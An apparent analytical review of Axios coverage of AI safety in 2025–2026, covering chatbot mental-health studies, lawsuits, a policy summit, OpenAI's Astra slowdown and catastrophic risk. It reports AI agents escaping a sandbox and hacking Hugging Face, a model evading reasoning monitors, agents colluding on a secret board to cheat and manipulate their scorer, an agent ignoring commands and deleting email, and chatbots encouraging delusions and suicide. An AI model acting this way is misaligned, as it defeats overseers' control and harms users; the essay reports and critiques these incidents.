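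These are shares of conversations, not people. If someone asks Claude for help with 30 work tasks a week and confides in it once, only about 3% of their conversations are emotional, but they might still depend heavily on that one. Anthropic could not check for this because its privacy method kept it from following individuals over time.

A more serious weakness of the finding about mood is that even a perfect reading of users' words would not show how they felt the next day, or whether a friend would have helped more. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) includes a section on validating the measure of sentiment, but validation cannot fill that gap. A chatbot can also cheer people up by agreeing with everything, so a user whose delusion Claude had encouraged might sound happier at the end of the chat and count as an improvement. Anthropic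 told Axios it had not studied how chatbots reinforce delusions. Miles McCain, one of its researchers, did not claim lasting benefits but called the absence of clear negative spirals "reassuring". It would be more reassuring if the company had looked at the extreme cases where spirals are most likely. The physician-researcher Eric Topol told Axios that the field needs large, rigorous trials that last longer. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without its data.

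For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media tested how chatbots respond to teenagers in trouble. Its researchers worked with Stanford psychiatrists and posed as teenagers with symptoms of 13 conditions, including anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis. They tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with single messages and with long conversations in which symptoms emerged gradually. The chatbots often responded appropriately to clear statements, and their handling of explicit talk of suicide had improved significantly. But in longer conversations they missed warning signs, got distracted by details or offered physical explanations for psychiatric symptoms. The group rated the risk "unacceptable" and advised teenagers not to use chatbots for emotional support.

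Axios' *Chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support* reported that verdict but left out the improvement on suicide, which matters to readers who know of the lawsuits over teenage deaths. It also didn't mention that the testers used Claude without teen protections, because Anthropic requires users to be adults and offers none. Common Sense Media acknowledges that its report judged replies and did not measure what happened to any teenager. The effect of a reply may depend on who else the teenager talks to, since a bad one may do little damage to someone who also talks to a parent and a mediocre one may help someone who has nobody else.

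Later testing of chatbots' replies had similar results. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported in May that the company Mpathic had found newer models better at handling explicit suicide risk than subtler signs, especially of eating disorders. RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026) put the share of young people who use chatbots for mental health advice at about one in five, up from one in eight a year earlier.

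OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, with alerts to parents about dangerous chats. Common Sense Media's testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the product refused explicit sexual roleplay but sent no alerts when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Ina Fried, not Morrone, wrote Axios' story about the results, *Not safe for kids* (2026).

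## Coverage of AI companies' safety claims and of AI policy

*AI optimism collides with public fear*, Morrone's March 26, 2026 article for Axios, covers the previous day's Axios AI+DC Summit, where politicians and technology executives discussed AI. She contrasts an industry that promises new jobs, higher productivity and a better daily life with Americans who "are worried about their kids, their power bills and their livelihoods".

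### The AI+DC Summit

Dina Powell McCormick, the president of Meta, called AI a "transformation of humanity" and an "equalizer" that could open up industries and jobs to more people. She urged rival companies to cooperate on shared "core values" around safety. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said AI was more unpopular than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. He warned companies that ignored AI's effects on people to expect "pitchforks" from left and right, but he called Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed moratorium on new data centers "idiocy". Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, talked about harm to children and communities near data centers. "No amount of profit justifies destroying children's lives," he said, and he predicted that voters would punish lawmakers who demanded nothing of the companies.

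Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said the Trump administration could support AI innovation and still address public fears. Morrone handles him best, making clear that he did not answer when pressed on jobs, child safety and rising costs. She writes that he kept returning to a pledge by Trump about household energy bills "rather than offering new specifics on AI guardrails".

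Her opening contrast between "Silicon Valley confidence and Washington anxiety" doesn't fit the speakers well. Kratsios works in the White House and was as confident as anyone, Warner rejected the toughest proposal mentioned, and Powell McCormick is the only person from the industry Morrone quotes. The article's only polling comes from Warner, and Morrone doesn't name the survey. Later reporting supports her general picture, though. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) put the share who thought so at 64%. The same month, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and White House officials had come to see AI leaders as a "monumental political liability", much as Warner had warned.

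Morrone makes clear in her first sentence that Axios was reporting on its own event, but Axios still had an interest in making the summit look newsworthy. Her article led an issue of AI+ that she also edited. In that issue, Axios thanked attendees and gave the date of the next summit. The second item, labeled "Exclusive", was an interview from the event with Lockheed Martin's chief technology officer. Morrone's article has no reaction from anyone outside the summit. Someone could usefully have asked what Powell McCormick's "core values" would require Meta to do.

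The article does not mention catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. A month earlier, the Axios column *AI's biggest threats* (2026) said that most voters fear AI could "threaten humanity", but Morrone's list of public worries omits this fear. The speakers may not have raised it, but she could have pointed that out.

### Lawsuits before laws

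Courts were already dealing with some of the harm to children that Hawley described. On March 9, in an issue that Morrone edited, Axios led with a story headlined on the web as *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*, about how lawsuits over chatbots could set safety standards. If a court holds a company liable for what its chatbot told someone, other companies have a reason to tighten their safeguards, so the ruling works as a standard without legislation. The prospect of judges and states each making their own rules could also push Congress to write national ones.

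The item cites three cases. The newest was a father's wrongful-death suit claiming that Google's chatbot Gemini had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Raise Risks of Opioid-Style Litigation Over Suicides* (2026) identifies it as *Gavalas v. Google*. In the second case, a Florida family sued Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbot characters, after a 14-year-old boy's suicide, and the companies settled in January. The third suit alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced delusions that led to a murder-suicide.

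A settlement, however, sets no legal standard. The Florida case supports the more modest claim that being sued changes how a company behaves. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) reports that Character.AI changed its safety practices after that litigation and barred children from its chatbots. This is better evidence of the lawsuits' influence than the Axios item, which mentions only the settlement.

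Google told Axios that its models "generally perform well in these types of challenging conversations" but are "not perfect", and that Gemini had referred the man to a crisis hotline several times. Those referrals are only weak evidence that Gemini responded safely, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline and still encourage a delusion elsewhere in the same long conversation. The White House position in the item concerns state regulation, not the lawsuits. The administration had tried to kill a Utah bill, which it called "unfixable", that would have required AI developers to disclose their safety and child-protection plans. Axios also reported that people on both the left and right worry that age-verification rules could lead to censorship.

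Max Tegmark, a physicist best known for warning that AI could destroy humanity, told Axios that the suicide cases might lead to rules requiring companies to test models for specific harms before release. He admitted that this was narrower than the testing some people want, but thought it could break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated". Axios describes him only as a physicist and "AI safety advocate", so readers might not realize that someone mainly concerned with extinction sees these cases as a way to get safety testing started.

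The lawsuits have multiplied since then. By May, OpenAI and other companies faced more than two dozen, The Star reported, including one that sought a court order to pause ChatGPT Health, a service for medical questions. Tech Justice Law, which brings such cases itself, reports in *Ensuring AI Safety* that eight states sued OpenAI on October 14 over risks to children. These are still only claims, and whether the headline's prediction about judges comes true depends on their rulings.

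The part about Congress has held up. In September, Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026) called consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year". In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law.

### The list of "danger moments"

The second item in the March 9 issue was "7 danger moments that show AI's darker side", although the newsletter printed only four of them. One was Morrone's story about the job-hunting agent Octavius Fabrius. In another, the Meta security researcher Summer Yue watched an OpenClaw agent delete her email and ignore her commands. She had tested it for weeks on a practice inbox and said she "got overconfident". The Stanford professor Andy Hall had found that agents sometimes changed their attitudes after repetitive work and passed the new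 attitudes on to their future selves.

The most alarming entry says that AI models "used nuclear weapons in 95% of games" in a study by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had three models play the leaders of nuclear-armed countries. *AI Can Chart a Course to Disaster Faster Than Humans Can Notice* (Peiris, 2026) reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one of 21 games. The university's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026), refers to threats of nuclear strikes, but Payne's blog post, which the newsletter quotes, says that tactical nuclear weapons were "deployed" in almost all games.

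AI+ left out the number of games and an important caveat. Two weeks earlier, Payne had told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He was more concerned that models already advise human strategists and will do so more often. With this caveat, readers could have seen how a result from a game could matter in a real crisis. Without it, a simulated nuclear war, a real deleted inbox and a week of unwanted job applications all look like the same sort of danger.

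### OpenAI's Astra slowdown

The August 19 issue of AI+, which Madison Mills hosted and Morrone edited, led with the news that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models for safety reasons. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

OpenAI had two reasons. In July its models had escaped a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and broken into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the break-in.

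The term comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that sets out which precautions a model requires. A model can reach the threshold in either of two ways:

- It finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develops working attacks on them, without human help.
- It devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

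A model at the level below, "high", needs safeguards against misuse before release. A critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The policy requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet the critical standard. The framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as an outcome that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or does economic damage on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars.

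OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let other work continue. On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI could argue that it had specified adequate safeguards in time and so obeyed its own rule, but a skeptic could reply that the rule required a full stop. Axios named the threshold without defining it or mentioning the rule, so its readers could not judge whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

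Axios also confused what Astra could do with what it was inclined to do. Sam Altman had written that OpenAI would act if models' capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios took this to suggest that Astra was showing signs of misalignment, meaning behavior that goes against its developers' intentions. The quotation doesn't support that, and OpenAI had slowed Astra because of its hacking ability. Altman did tell another journalist that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", but he didn't name Astra in the remark Axios quoted. Fortune (2026) reported that the models in the Hugging Face attack were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed model that OpenAI later deactivated.

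### How Axios compared Anthropic

Axios called the contrast between the companies "a bit of a script flip" because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public. It reported Anthropic's position that no pause was needed if the company followed the safeguards in its new 186-page risk report. As a counterpoint, it included Anthropic's argument that its commitment to developing AI safely had not changed.

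Axios had already published facts that complicate this. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but withdrew that promise in February. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. Whatever the merits of that argument, the August 19 item should have mentioned the withdrawal.

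The item also made Anthropic's report sound more confident than it was. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic was also less sure of its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what models could do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treated a different disclosure as more serious. For eleven months, filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on conversations with contractors. This was directly relevant to Anthropic's case against a pause, which depended on the company following its safeguards.

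Axios reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to computer systems and that they had received internet access by accident. This was true of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, which the UK AI Security Institute had made public on August 4. In that case, testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions.

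The outside comments are better than the comparison. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and said companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom called OpenAI's effort legitimate but thought its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment inside the company. Axios also observed that "neither is stopping", which usefully corrects its own headline, "OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff".

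### Astra's release

The slowdown was short. OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the critical threshold and declared the safeguards sufficient. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

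OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. It planned to let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to evade the systems that read its written reasoning, it sometimes succeeded. This weakens the case for release, since monitoring was one of the three protections OpenAI had emphasized in August. OpenAI said its evidence of evasion came largely from tests like these, but it also found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI itself set the threshold and decided the results were good enough.

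Axios was more skeptical of both companies in the September 2 issue of AI+, which Morrone also edited. It reported that they were trying to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Axios expected their public statements to "vacillate between optimistic and cautious" as they prepared to sell shares.

### Catastrophic risk and present harms

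These pieces treat the two kinds of danger very differently. The March lawsuits item describes a dead boy, a grieving father and a company that has to answer for what its chatbot wrote. The Astra item does not describe how the model could help cause thousands of deaths, though its maker feared it might, and instead covers a threshold, a rival and a release schedule.

Morrone's writing contains little on catastrophic risk. Her summit report omits it, and in July 2025 she and Scott Rosenberg mentioned it only in passing, writing that fears that AI "might destroy humanity" had not slowed it down. They did not say whether they thought the fears were justified. OpenAI's decision a year later is a partial exception to their claim, though a delay of less than a month does little to refute it. On May 31, 2024, Morrone was a guest on *Techsploder*, Jason Howell's technology podcast. The episode notes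 list her thoughts on the "promise and peril of AI" as a topic but do not describe them.

Reporters have good reasons to concentrate on documented harms. A lawsuit provides named people, records and a defendant to question, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction. Attention to a particular harm can also change a product, as it did in the Character.AI case. Warnings about the future are often harder to separate from the interests of the people who issue them. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

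Dramatic scenarios can also distract people from more likely ones. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that fixation on AI launching nuclear weapons has led researchers and policymakers to neglect more realistic threats. According to a study of nearly 70,000 headlines, summarized in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025), alarmist news coverage has made public fear of AI disproportionate to what it can do. But counting alarming headlines cannot establish how much fear is justified, and the study came out a year before the Hugging Face attack.

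The opposing argument is that some harms are too large to wait for. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 100 million people amounts to 100,000 expected deaths, far more than in all the chatbot lawsuits combined, though nobody knows whether one in a thousand is close to the true probability. OpenAI nevertheless accepts in its framework that a company may need strong safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". Peiris argues that a series of steps by an AI model may look dangerous only when it is too late to change course. Lawsuits help little here because they normally begin after someone has been hurt, and no damages could make up for a catastrophe.

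Coverage that waits for victims could therefore miss the period when precautions are still possible. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) make the related argument that policymakers should consider Anthropic's Mythos model in terms of loss of human control, not only criminal misuse.

Other writers at Axios cover this. In September its founders VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, called AI both underwhelming in daily use and "terrifying in its trajectory". A technology editor does not have to mention extinction in every article, but leaving it out of the summit report is harder to defend than leaving it out of a story about one product, because the report set out to describe what the public feared about AI.

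The choice between documented harms and larger dangers is also less stark than it was in March, because some evidence about loss of control now comes from real incidents. Another item in the September 2 issue reported that thousands of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board before the Hugging Face attack. Ajeya Cotra of the research group METR, who helped investigate, told Axios that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the test answers. They tried to understand and manipulate the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. Cotra called relying only on better-secured test environments a "losing battle". The item also reported that the investigation was seriously limited, because investigators had six days to examine the evidence and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack. Although the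 item never mentions extinction, it is the best treatment of catastrophic risk in these issues because it describes specific behavior and shows readers how far to trust the account.
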